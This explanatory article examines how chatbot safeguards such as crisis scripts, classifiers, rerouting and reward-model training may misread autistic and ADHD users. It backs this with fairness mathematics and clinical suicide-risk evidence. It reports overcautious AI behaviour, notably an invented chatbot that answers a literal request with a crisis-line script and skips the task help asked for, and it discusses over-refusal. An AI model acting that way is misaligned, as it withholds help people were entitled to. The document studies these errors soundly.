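# Disability and neurodivergence in the design of AI safety behaviours

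## What AI safety behaviours are, and who counts as neurodivergent

AI safety behaviours, or safeguards, are what an AI system does to prevent harm. A chatbot may refuse a request, show a helpline number or suggest a break, and a social network's moderation system may take down a post. Most safeguards depend on signs of danger in what people write, and people do not all write alike. Neurodivergent people have minds that develop or work differently from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Such a system may wrongly classify them as in danger, or fail to detect that they are.

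In an invented example, an autistic woman comes home from work and types four hundred words into a chatbot, without a greeting. She writes that her office has moved the desks, the new light hums, a colleague eats crisps behind her, and she "cannot do this any more". She says she is going to shut down, and asks in what order she should email her manager, cook and wash her hair. She means all of it literally. By "this" she means the desk, and "shutdown" is many autistic people's word for the silent withdrawal that follows too much noise or strain. The chatbot replies that she seems to be carrying a lot, that she is not alone, and that she can call a crisis line now, but it doesn't suggest an order for the tasks.

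### The safeguards and what produces them

What went wrong there depends on which part of the system intervened. It may have been the chatbot itself, because of how it was trained. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers judged appropriate on the basis of human feedback and the company's own idea of Claude's character. It may instead have been a classifier, a separate model that scores the conversation for some property, such as suicidal intent, and triggers a safeguard when the score passes a threshold. Or it may have been an instruction in the system prompt, a text in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation.

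The difference matters to the user because she can tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood her, and it may adjust, but she can't change a banner by replying to it.

| Safeguard | What the user meets | What usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines all or part of a request | Training and written instructions; a classifier may also block an answer |
| Crisis message | A helpline number or a banner | Training, if the chatbot writes it; a classifier, if it is a banner |
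| Rerouting | A different model answers from the one the user chose | An automatic detector of sensitive messages, which works as a classifier |
| Break reminder | A nudge to pause | Probably a timer |
| Challenge to a possible delusion | The chatbot disputes a belief and suggests help | Training and written instructions |
| Discouragement of emotional reliance | The chatbot points the user towards other people | Training; in some versions, written instructions |
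| Age restriction | A teenager's version of the service, or a closed account | A classifier |
| Removal of text | A post or an answer disappears | A classifier |

Companies mix these methods. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. ChatGPT is trained to refer users to helplines, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). On Claude's website, a classifier shows the banner instead, and fiction about suicide can trigger it.

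Rerouting is harder for the user to see. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a router that would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025) that the switch works message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks. OpenAI ties the break reminder to very long sessions, which suggests that, unlike the other behaviours, it does not depend on the content of the text. It would therefore reach anyone who likes to stay with one subject for an evening.

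Age restriction can also work without the user stating their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists conversation topics, times of day and the age of the account among the signals used to estimate a user's age. An adult mistaken for a teenager has to send a selfie or an identity document to have the restrictions removed.

Two of the trained behaviours involve a judgement about the user's mind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply for each. In one, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft can do that, offers calming exercises and mentions a crisis line. The other concerns emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The user writes only that they like talking to AIs more than to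 real people, and nothing in the sample shows that a relationship has suffered, but the reply still steers them back towards people.

An autistic person might write that same sentence as a plain report. For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. They quote one autistic user who found it refreshing that a chatbot takes no offence at a matter-of-fact reply. Whether this preference is a warning sign or a sensible way to save energy surely depends on the person.

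Claude's written instructions cover similar topics. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model not to reinforce beliefs that suggest mania or psychosis, and adds that reasonable disagreement does not count as detachment from reality. Such instructions can change between versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompt with its predecessor and reported that it no longer includes explicit rules against fostering dependence.

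Newer safeguards also use context from beyond a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk and that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. These notes should help with danger that builds slowly, but they could also carry a misreading from one conversation into the next.

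### Neurodivergence, autism, ADHD and masking

"Neurodivergent" is a broad term, not a diagnosis. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, apply it to people with ADHD, autism, dyslexia and other cognitive variations. The majority are called "neurotypical". Neurodivergent and disabled people are overlapping groups, and the overlap is large, but not every neurodivergent person identifies as disabled, and most kinds of disability are unrelated to neurodivergence.

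Clinicians diagnose autism from lifelong difficulties in social communication, together with repetitive behaviour, intense interests, a need for routine or unusual responses to sound, light and touch. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have lasting trouble with attention, with restlessness and impulsiveness, or with both, that interferes with daily life. Many people have both conditions. In surveys, most autistic people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", though some prefer the second.

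The CDC, the US public health agency, found that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds (3.2%) had been identified as autistic in the 16 communities it tracked in 2022. The agency cautions that this figure may not represent the whole country, and both the rates and the ways of identifying autism varied widely between communities. The figure also does not show how many adult chatbot users are autistic, including those who were never diagnosed.

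Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. A person may force eye contact, rehearse small talk, or rewrite an email until it sounds warm. Gupta and Buryi draw on qualitative research by Hull and colleagues, who described masking as a mixture of suppression and compensation that may harm mental health. Gupta and Buryi also draw on Pearson and Rose, who see masking as a way of coping with stigma rather than a free choice.

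Any system that judges people by their text has to account for masking. In the posts that Ma and colleagues gathered, one autistic user ran messages through ChatGPT "to sound less like an AI", and another was glad not to have to mask with a chatbot. A safeguard may therefore receive text that has been polished until the writer's strain no longer shows, or text plain enough to alarm a reader who is used to padding.

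### Two models of disability and the double empathy problem

Suppose the woman with the humming light complains to the company. It might answer that her autism makes her write misleadingly, and that she should learn to signal that she is fine. That answer follows the medical model of disability, in which the disability lies in a person's body or mind and the remedy is treatment or training. In the social model, the disability lies in surroundings that other people built for themselves. On that view, just as a wheelchair user's problem is the stairs, the woman's problem is a safeguard built around how other people write.

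The social model is incomplete, since some impairments hurt or exhaust people no matter what anyone builds. But it is the more useful of the two models for judging a product, because the company can change the product.

The sociologist Damian Milton made a related argument about autism in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). He disputed the idea that autistic people simply lack "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. Conversations between autistic and non-autistic people do break down, but Milton attributed this to both people. He called it the "double empathy problem", defined as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", meaning that each finds the other hard to read. Milton also argued that non-autistic people feel such a breakdown more sharply because it is unusual for them, while for autistic people it is common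 and often traumatic. Autistic people may also have to study the majority to get by, while the majority has little need to study them.

The evidence for this is uneven. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to recognise autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and others in which they interpreted a direct, literal manner as rude. Eye contact and small noises of agreement go with better rapport between non-autistic partners, but the review *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that rapport between autistic partners is better when there is less of both.

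A stronger claim is that information travels better between people of the same neurotype. An earlier experiment by Crompton's group, with 72 people, supported this. Participants passed a story down a line, and mixed lines lost more of it than all-autistic or all-non-autistic lines. The 2025 study repeated this with 311 people at three sites and found no difference between mixed and matched lines for either a fictional story or a factual text. On the fictional story, all-autistic lines lost detail somewhat faster than non-autistic ones, a difference that nobody had predicted and that was only just significant (p = 0.042).

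Results on rapport conflict too. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025), 143 adults built towers in groups of four, and the all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than the mixed groups did. In the story experiment, however, people in the non-autistic lines reported higher rapport.

The best-supported part of the theory is that non-autistic people often misread autistic people, and this is also the part most relevant to safeguards. If mostly non-autistic people supply the feedback and example answers that a chatbot learns from, the chatbot may learn their misreadings too. This is an analogy with Milton's theory, which was about two people, so it needs its own evidence. It is plausible, though, because Anthropic trains Claude partly on human preferences and OpenAI had clinicians write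 ideal replies. Neither company mentions autistic people in its account of that work.

### Text about disabled people, text by them, and disclosure

Research on AI and disability addresses several different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Small changes to the invented message show how these questions differ.

If a journalist described the woman's day and used the word "autistic", the issue would be how a system treats text about disabled people, whoever wrote it. A toxicity classifier, for example, might give a sentence a worse score because it contains a word for a disability. The woman's own message never uses the word, so the issue there is how a system treats text written by a disabled person when its only cues are length, bluntness or spelling. If she had begun with "I'm autistic", that would have been a disclosure, and the issue would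 be what the system does with that information.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a user told a model that he was an autistic dad, and it replied, "I'm sorry to hear that." A filter for offensive language would not flag that reply. Disclosure can also go well. In one of the posts that Ma and colleagues studied, a person described typing "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and said that it had helped.

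Many users will never tell a chatbot that they are disabled or neurodivergent. Some fear stigma from the model or a leak of their data, as Wohn and colleagues note, and others have no diagnosis to disclose. The chatbot may not raise the subject either. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude not to name a diagnosis that the user has not mentioned. This rule protects users from amateur diagnosis, but it also means safeguards that work well only after disclosure leave out users who don't disclose.

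### Too much intervention and too little

The crisis script in the invented exchange is a false positive, a safeguard triggered when there was no danger. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that such a response can do harm, because some users feel rejected when a supportive conversation suddenly turns into a scripted referral or a refusal, and those in severe distress may end up more alone than before. The argument rests on users' accounts, which don't establish how often this happens.

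Some months later, the same woman might be in real danger and write three calm, orderly sentences ending in a practical question, which the chatbot answers. This is a false negative, a real danger that the safeguard missed. OpenAI has acknowledged misses among its users in general, some because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. In 2025 it gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and announces a plan to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this for play.

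Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to avoid two errors, being too cautious and not being cautious enough. Anthropic tests Claude for "over-refusing and over-sharing", and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". These aims cover users as a whole, but each error needs its own test for neurodivergent users. A safeguard that rarely interrupts autistic people may also rarely detect when they are in trouble, and one that interrupts them constantly may still miss the person who needs it.

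## How one threshold can err more often for a minority of users

Both errors depend on where a company sets a classifier's threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are fine. A classifier could avoid this tradeoff only if it scored every dangerous message above every harmless one, and nobody has built one that does this for suicidal intent.

Engineers describe the result with three rates. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of dangerous messages that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous. In a footnote to its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI accepts that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a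 very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 100,000 users each send one message, and 0.15% of them, or 150 people, are in danger. (OpenAI estimates that this share of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The other numbers are invented.) A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 135 of the 150, but also about 1,000 of the other 99,850 users. Only about 12% of its flags would be right, even though the classifier is good, because so few users are in danger.

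Clinicians face the same arithmetic. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The comparison is loose, because forecasting a death is harder than recognising present danger.

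### When one group's harmless messages score higher

Suppose that harmless messages from one group, perhaps people who write as bluntly as the woman with the humming light, score on average half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than other people's. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a threshold with a 1% false positive rate for other people is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The same threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above this group's average, so it wrongly flags 3.4% of the group's harmless messages.

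| Per 100,000 users | Most users | Group whose harmless messages score higher | Same group, with three times the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| People in danger whom the classifier flags | 135 | 135 | 405 |
| Harmless users whom it flags | about 1,000 | about 3,380 | about 3,370 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Precision | 12% | 4% | 11% |

In the last column, danger is assumed to be three times as common in the group, which is a question for clinical research. Precision then returns to 11%, against 12% for other users. A company that checked only precision would find nothing wrong, although the classifier interrupts the group's harmless members more than three times as often as other harmless users.

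The overall false positive rate would not reveal the problem either. If the group makes up 3% of users, its higher error rate raises the overall rate only from 1% to about 1.07%. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), a research roadmap, describes such aggregate measures as a common way to evaluate AI systems.

A shift towards lower scores makes the classifier miss more people in danger. If masking lowers the scores of messages from group members in danger by half a standard deviation, sensitivity falls from 90% to 78%, and the classifier misses 33 of every 150 such people instead of 15. Both shifts can happen in one group, with a blunt complaint about an office scoring too high and a composed message from someone in danger scoring too low. Moving the threshold then reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

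### What can be equal and what cannot

One standard of fairness, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) called equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal error rates, meaning the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. Their remedy does not change the classifier but can give each group its own threshold.

If all of the group's messages, both dangerous and harmless, score half a standard deviation too high, raising the group's threshold by the same amount restores both the false positive rate and sensitivity. If only the harmless messages score too high, the higher threshold brings false positives back to 1% but cuts sensitivity to 78%. Equalising both rates then means making the system less accurate for everyone else. Separate thresholds also require the system to know who belongs to the group, and many users won't or can't say.

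Calibration is a different standard, which requires scores to match actual risk. For example, if the classifier gives people a 20% risk, a fifth of them should be in danger, whichever group they belong to. A related standard, predictive parity, requires equal precision across groups, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group are in danger.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that all of these conditions can hold at once only if the groups have the same base rate or the classifier predicts perfectly. They worked with average scores, requiring that the average for people in danger be the same in each group, and likewise the average for people who are fine.

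A little algebra shows the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members in danger, and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

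Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the matching result for thresholds from a single equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

A group might have three times the base rate of other users, with sensitivity still at 90%. Keeping precision at 12% for this group would require a false positive rate of 3%, three times everyone else's. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% instead, precision would rise to 29%, and a flag on a member of this group would be much stronger evidence of danger than a flag on anyone else.

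This research grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so high-risk ratings that were equally accurate for both groups had to produce different error rates.

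I don't think the same defence works if a company uses it for the last column of the table, even though equal precision would produce a 3% false positive rate anyway.

The theorems describe the choice that remains once the scores are as good as possible, but these scores can still be improved. Removing the shift would give the group a 1% false positive rate and 29% precision without making anyone worse off.

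The error rate that matters differs from person to person. The woman with the humming light was fine, so her chance of getting an unwanted crisis script is the false positive rate. A clinician who reviews flagged conversations needs to know the precision, which is the share of those conversations that call for help. At 4%, the clinician may well stop trusting the flags. Someone in danger needs high sensitivity, which is the chance that the system flags a person who is in danger.

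The consequences of a flag also matter. Chouldechova analyses cases where a high-risk rating leads to a penalty and notes that elsewhere it leads to help. A crisis message can help a user by adding a banner or penalise them by cutting off the conversation.

### Where a shift in scores could come from

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector of AI-written text flagged posts by likely autistic writers significantly more often than other posts. Nobody could be sure which writers were autistic, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

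Training data is one possible cause. Trewin (2018) explains in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that machine learning finds patterns, and that developers often treat unusual cases as noise. Even when they keep those cases, the model may have too few of any one kind to learn from. A classifier trained on few examples of "shutdown" in its autistic sense has little basis for scoring it as harmless. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites research on similar mistakes outside text, including hiring software that can treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence.

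More data would not help if the labels were wrong. Annotators usually decide which training examples count as dangerous, and a majority vote often settles their disagreements. Suppose 3% of annotators are autistic, three annotators read each message, and autistic and non-autistic annotators read a certain kind of message differently. The majority label reflects the autistic reading only when at least two of the three are autistic, which happens about 0.3% of the time, well below their 3% share of annotators. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) raises this problem for labels of anti-autistic speech, where a mostly non-autistic panel may miss what autistic annotators recognise.

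Experimental evidence suggests that majority votes throw away useful information. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Raters disagreed on 85% of the prompt and reply pairs. Models trained on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. The researchers compared raters by gender, politics and ethnicity, but not disability, so the size of the effect for disabled people is unknown.

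A chatbot's own replies depend on a different kind of score. In preference training, raters choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to score the preferred replies higher, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that score well. The reward model is given no information about who the raters were. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that without this information, the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the alternatives.

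Borda count ignores how much a choice matters to each voter. In one example, a college advice chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

The same thing could happen with replies to a crisis message. Suppose 97 of 100 raters mildly prefer a reply with a helpline, and three, who write bluntly themselves, strongly prefer a direct answer. If the helpline benefits each of the 97 by one point and harms each of the three by 50, it does more harm than good, by 150 points to 97. The reward model still learns to favour the helpline reply, because the comparisons record only which reply each person chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no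 method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

They also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The 97 raters might be right about the helpline if it saves the life of someone whose message looked just as ordinary.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with public opinion surveys and found that the models tended to match the opinions of the same demographic groups better than those of others. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view did not fix this. The comparison did not cover disability.

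*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training teaches models neurotypical norms. The researchers asked models to rewrite Reddit sentences, once as an autistic person and once as a neurotypical person. The "autistic" versions kept slightly fewer of the original words than the neurotypical versions, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one model often returned an empty placeholder instead of an autistic version. The experiment did not compare the same models before and after safety training, so it can't show that the training caused these results.

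Researchers have proposed fixes. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can see where raters may disagree for a reason. Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to serve whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their alternative learns from traits that the groups share. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even a method that accounts for diversity can end up selecting one acceptable answer and discarding the rest.

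Finally, the same words can be evidence of different things. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling disconnected from other people among the signs of suicide risk. An autistic person may report feeling disconnected because they have felt that way around non-autistic people all their life. This could still be a sign of risk, but it is weak evidence that anything has changed today.

Relying on keywords can lead a model both to flag acceptable language and to miss offensive language. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models to identify anti-autistic language. The models often marked "aspie" and "autie" as offensive even when autistic people used the words for themselves. They also did not flag sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", despite 58 examples in which human annotators had labelled such language anti-autistic.

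### Whether disability is too varied for group statistics

All these comparisons assume that "autistic users" is a sensible group to measure. Trewin doubts it. Disabilities differ in kind and severity, they change over time, and many people keep them private. A group average can also hide the people a system treats worst.

Trewin imagines 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 interviews. Selecting the same share of each group would put one disabled person on the shortlist. The employer could meet that target even if a badly built online test shut out all five applicants who use screen readers or magnifiers.

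This variety is a good reason to look beyond a single average, but the average is still useful. In the worked example, the two groups overlap heavily, with about 31% of the group's harmless messages scoring below the average for everyone else, yet the false positive rate still more than triples.

Greater variation in a group's scores can by itself cause both more false positives and more missed cases. If the group's scores have the same averages as everyone else's but spread 25% more widely, its false positive rate rises to about 3.1% and sensitivity falls to about 85%.

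Small samples are a harder problem. If a company tests 100 harmless messages from autistic users and the classifier flags three, the true rate of false alarms might be 3%, but a classifier with a 1% rate would flag three or more about 8% of the time by chance. A thousand messages would be enough to distinguish the two rates. Measuring how often the classifier misses people in danger takes far more data. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 100 people in danger means examining about 67,000 members of the group. Dividing the group further, by gender or a second diagnosis, makes each estimate less certain.

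*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes statistical tests that allow for uncertainty, and a standard of good enough treatment for each subgroup rather than exactly equal treatment. For a safeguard, that might mean the same limit on false positives for every subgroup.

Another approach, individual fairness, which Trewin also discusses, avoids group labels by requiring a system to treat similar people similarly. A tester could write one harmless request in a blunt style, a rambling style and a padded style, and check whether the safeguard responds to all three alike. Deciding which messages count as similar is difficult, since a change of style may occasionally indicate distress.

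Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, object to treating fairness as the goal. One of their cases is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. A fairness test might show that the software works badly for girls and for children who aren't white, and developers could respond with more varied data. Even if it then worked equally well for every child, it would still strengthen the power of medical gatekeepers over autistic people, and the diagnosis itself can expose a child to harm.

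The same criticism applies to a crisis classifier. Equal error rates would not give users any way to dispute a classification, or any say in what happens after a flag. The rates still matter, because evidence of whom a safeguard harms strengthens the case that a company should withdraw or redesign it.

Research has done little to settle this question. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, found only eight papers on discrimination against disabled people.

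Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, suggest an approach that does not depend on a uniform group. UK equality law requires reasonable adjustments for disabled individuals, and a claimant can show indirect discrimination without statistics. A company could follow the same principle by letting a user turn off a safeguard that keeps misfiring, or change how it responds, without requiring proof that it misfires for autistic people in general. Group statistics would still help find unreported problems, especially cases where the safeguard missed a user in danger, because that user may never complain.

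## Clinical evidence on how neurodivergent people show distress and risk

The worked example assumed a threefold base rate, which is close to the best estimate for deaths by suicide among autistic people. Santomauro, Hedley and Sahin pooled the available studies in *The global burden of suicide mortality among people on the autism spectrum* and found that autistic people were 2.85 times as likely as others to die by suicide (95% interval 2.05 to 4.03). The ratio was higher for females than for males, and the University of Queensland, where Santomauro works, gives a ratio above five for autistic people without intellectual disability. The pooled studies were few and came from a small number of countries.

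*A systematic review and meta-analysis of suicidality* (Newell, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) combined 36 studies of 48,186 autistic and possibly autistic people without intellectual disability. About 34% had thought about suicide, 22% had made plans, and 24% had attempted suicide or shown other suicidal behaviour. Rates were similar among people with and without a diagnosis, so a safeguard that accounted only for diagnosed users would leave out others at similar risk.

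Individual studies report very different rates, partly because they measure different things. *Self-harm and suicidality experiences of autistic and non-autistic adults* reports that 73% of autistic adults in midlife and old age had at some time felt that life was not worth living, against 26% of other adults. That is a much broader measure than having thought of killing oneself. Baker, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, found a recorded attempt for only 1.7% of 2.3 million autistic people in US health records. But their data included children as young as five, covered at most ten years, and missed attempts that clinicians had not coded as such.

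For ADHD, the reviews *The impacts associated with having ADHD* and *Functional Impairments and Adverse Outcomes Associated with ADHD* both rely on a meta-analysis by Septier. In that analysis, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.37 times as high among people with ADHD as among others, and the odds of death by suicide were 6.69 times as high. The figure for deaths is very uncertain. Its confidence interval starts at 3.24, and the two reviews give different upper limits, 13.79 and 17.39. Results from national studies also vary. *Risk factors of suicidal spectrum behaviors in adults and adolescents* describes a Swedish study in which the odds of dying by suicide were about 12 times as high, and a Danish one in which the rate was about three times as high.

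Many neurodivergent people also have depression or another psychiatric condition, which raises anyone's risk of self-harm and suicide. *Self-Harm Events and Suicide Deaths Among Autistic Individuals in Ontario, Canada* used the records of about 76,000 autistic people. After the researchers adjusted for local income, rural residence, intellectual disability and psychiatric diagnoses, autistic females still had an 83% higher risk of self-harm that led to emergency care, and autistic males a 47% higher risk. Psychiatric diagnoses did account for the excess of suicide deaths. A smaller Finnish study, which Baker and colleagues cite, found no excess of self-harm after adjustment. For ADHD, the excess found in Sweden remained after adjustment for psychiatric conditions, but some reviewers attribute much of the link to other problems, such as substance misuse.

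Adjusting for depression helps researchers study causes. But if years of isolation make an autistic person depressed, and the depression leads to a suicide attempt, the adjustment removes part of the risk that person faces. Some autistic people who use a chatbot will be depressed, so the unadjusted figures are the better guide to how many may need help. They are also the best argument against simply switching safeguards off for autistic users.

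These findings don't justify treating autism itself as a warning sign. Among the autistic people in Baker and colleagues' records, those with a psychiatric diagnosis were about 30 times as likely to have a recorded suicide attempt as those without one. Part of this gap may exist because an attempt often leads to a diagnosis.

### Measurement invariance and the suicide questionnaires

Many of the figures on suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts come from questionnaires written for the general population. This is a problem if autistic people understand the questions differently. Suppose a doctor measured depression by asking how often people go to parties. An answer of "never" would be informative about someone who used to love parties, but not about someone who never went.

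A questionnaire has measurement invariance when its questions measure the same thing in the same way in two groups. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which treats each answer as partly the result of an unseen quantity, here suicidality, and estimates each question's loading, which is how strongly it is tied to that quantity. There are four tests, each stricter than the last. The same questions must belong together in both groups, the loadings must match, equally suicidal people must give equal answers, and the measurement error must be the same. Total scores can be safely compared only if the questionnaire passes the first three tests.

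*Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults* (Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) reports these tests on the SBQ-R, a widely used set of four questions, in 188 autistic adults and 183 adults from the general population. The questions belonged together in both groups, but their loadings differed, so the researchers did not run the remaining tests.

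The clearest difference was in the question about how likely the person is to attempt suicide "someday", which had a loading of 0.86 among autistic adults and 0.80 among the others. The question about having told someone was slightly less closely related to suicidality among autistic adults (0.69 against 0.71), but this difference was borderline on a lenient test (p = 0.053) and disappeared on a stricter one. Although these gaps are not huge, Cassidy and colleagues concluded that researchers should not compare total scores between the groups or apply the usual cut-off to autistic people.

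To find out why the answers differed, they asked 15 of the autistic adults to think aloud while filling in the form. They then used these findings, further interviews and a survey of 251 people to write an adapted version, the SBQ-ASC, which Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2021) describe in *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire*.

| Question in the SBQ-R | What autistic adults found difficult | What the SBQ-ASC does instead |
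|---|---|---|
| Have you ever thought about or attempted suicide? | Unclear what counts as a plan; no option between a passing thought and a plan | Adds an option for serious thoughts without a plan |
| How often in the past year? | The top answer, five or more times, seemed low; nothing about intensity | Goes up to one or more times a day, and asks how long intense thoughts last |
| Have you ever told someone? | Some had nobody to tell; the question combines two questions | Separates thoughts, intended attempts and past attempts, and can ask why the person told nobody |
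| How likely is an attempt someday? | "Someday" could be next week or in thirty years | Asks how likely the person is to act on intense thoughts, with a picture of a measuring jug or thermometer as an optional aid |

The "someday" question was the hardest to answer, but it was the most strongly linked to the other questions. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that people who could not picture the future may have based their answers on what they had done in the past.

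Cassidy and colleagues tested the new questionnaire, the SBQ-ASC, on 308 autistic, 113 possibly autistic and 268 non-autistic adults. At the recommended cut-off, it identified 82% of the autistic and possibly autistic people who had ever attempted suicide, and correctly ruled out a past attempt in 81% of those who had not. These figures are inflated because the questionnaire itself gives points for a past attempt. Its structure also differed between autistic and non-autistic adults, so their total scores still cannot be compared. Cassidy and colleagues recommend it only for research, not for predicting who will attempt suicide. Short questionnaires predict this poorly in any population, and UK clinical guidelines advise against using them for that purpose.

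Among people in the larger sample who had attempted suicide, 14% of the autistic and possibly autistic adults reported having had no plan, compared with 13% of the non-autistic adults. The researchers had expected a higher share in the autistic group because several autistic people had described impulsive, unplanned attempts in the interviews. But only 23 non-autistic people had made an attempt, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

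### Cues that a chatbot might misread

The evidence is strongest for literal answers, because the interviews recorded the misunderstandings directly. One participant wondered whether a plan, once made, counts for all eternity. Someone who thinks this way might truthfully answer "no" when a chatbot asks about a plan, and still be in danger. The interviews did not measure how often clinicians draw the wrong conclusion from such an answer.

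Many autistic people, though not all, have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A system that relies on users to say they feel despair could therefore miss that they are in danger. Sabo, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences of self-harm, suicidal ideation and mental health care among autistic youth*, interviewed seven autistic people aged 15 to 23, many of whom found it hard to describe their emotions and therefore hard to get support. In the SBQ-ASC study, 29% of the autistic adults who had kept their suicidality to themselves said they weren't sure how to express it, compared with 10% of the non-autistic adults. That study didn't measure alexithymia, and people can struggle to express suicidality for other reasons.

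Most of the autistic adults in the same study (68%) had told someone about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The figure for the non-autistic adults was 34%, but they had also had far fewer such thoughts.

The evidence on flat or blunt wording is indirect. Wilson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Autistic Adults’ Experiences Seeking and Receiving Support for Mental Health*, interviewed 33 autistic adults with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, most of them born in Australia. One participant felt that clinicians did not trust them to be doing their best to communicate. Another described a doctor who yelled at them for emailing a psychologist instead of phoning. These accounts are good evidence of friction, but only from the patients' side. Nobody tested whether clinicians overestimate suicide risk when a patient is blunt, so the claim that they do is conjecture. The clinical literature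 offers somewhat more support for the claim that clinicians underestimate risk. *Underrecognized suicidality in higher functioning youth with autism spectrum disorder* argues that how young people present is obscured by masking and by "diagnostic overshadowing", in which clinicians attribute new symptoms to a diagnosis they already know about.

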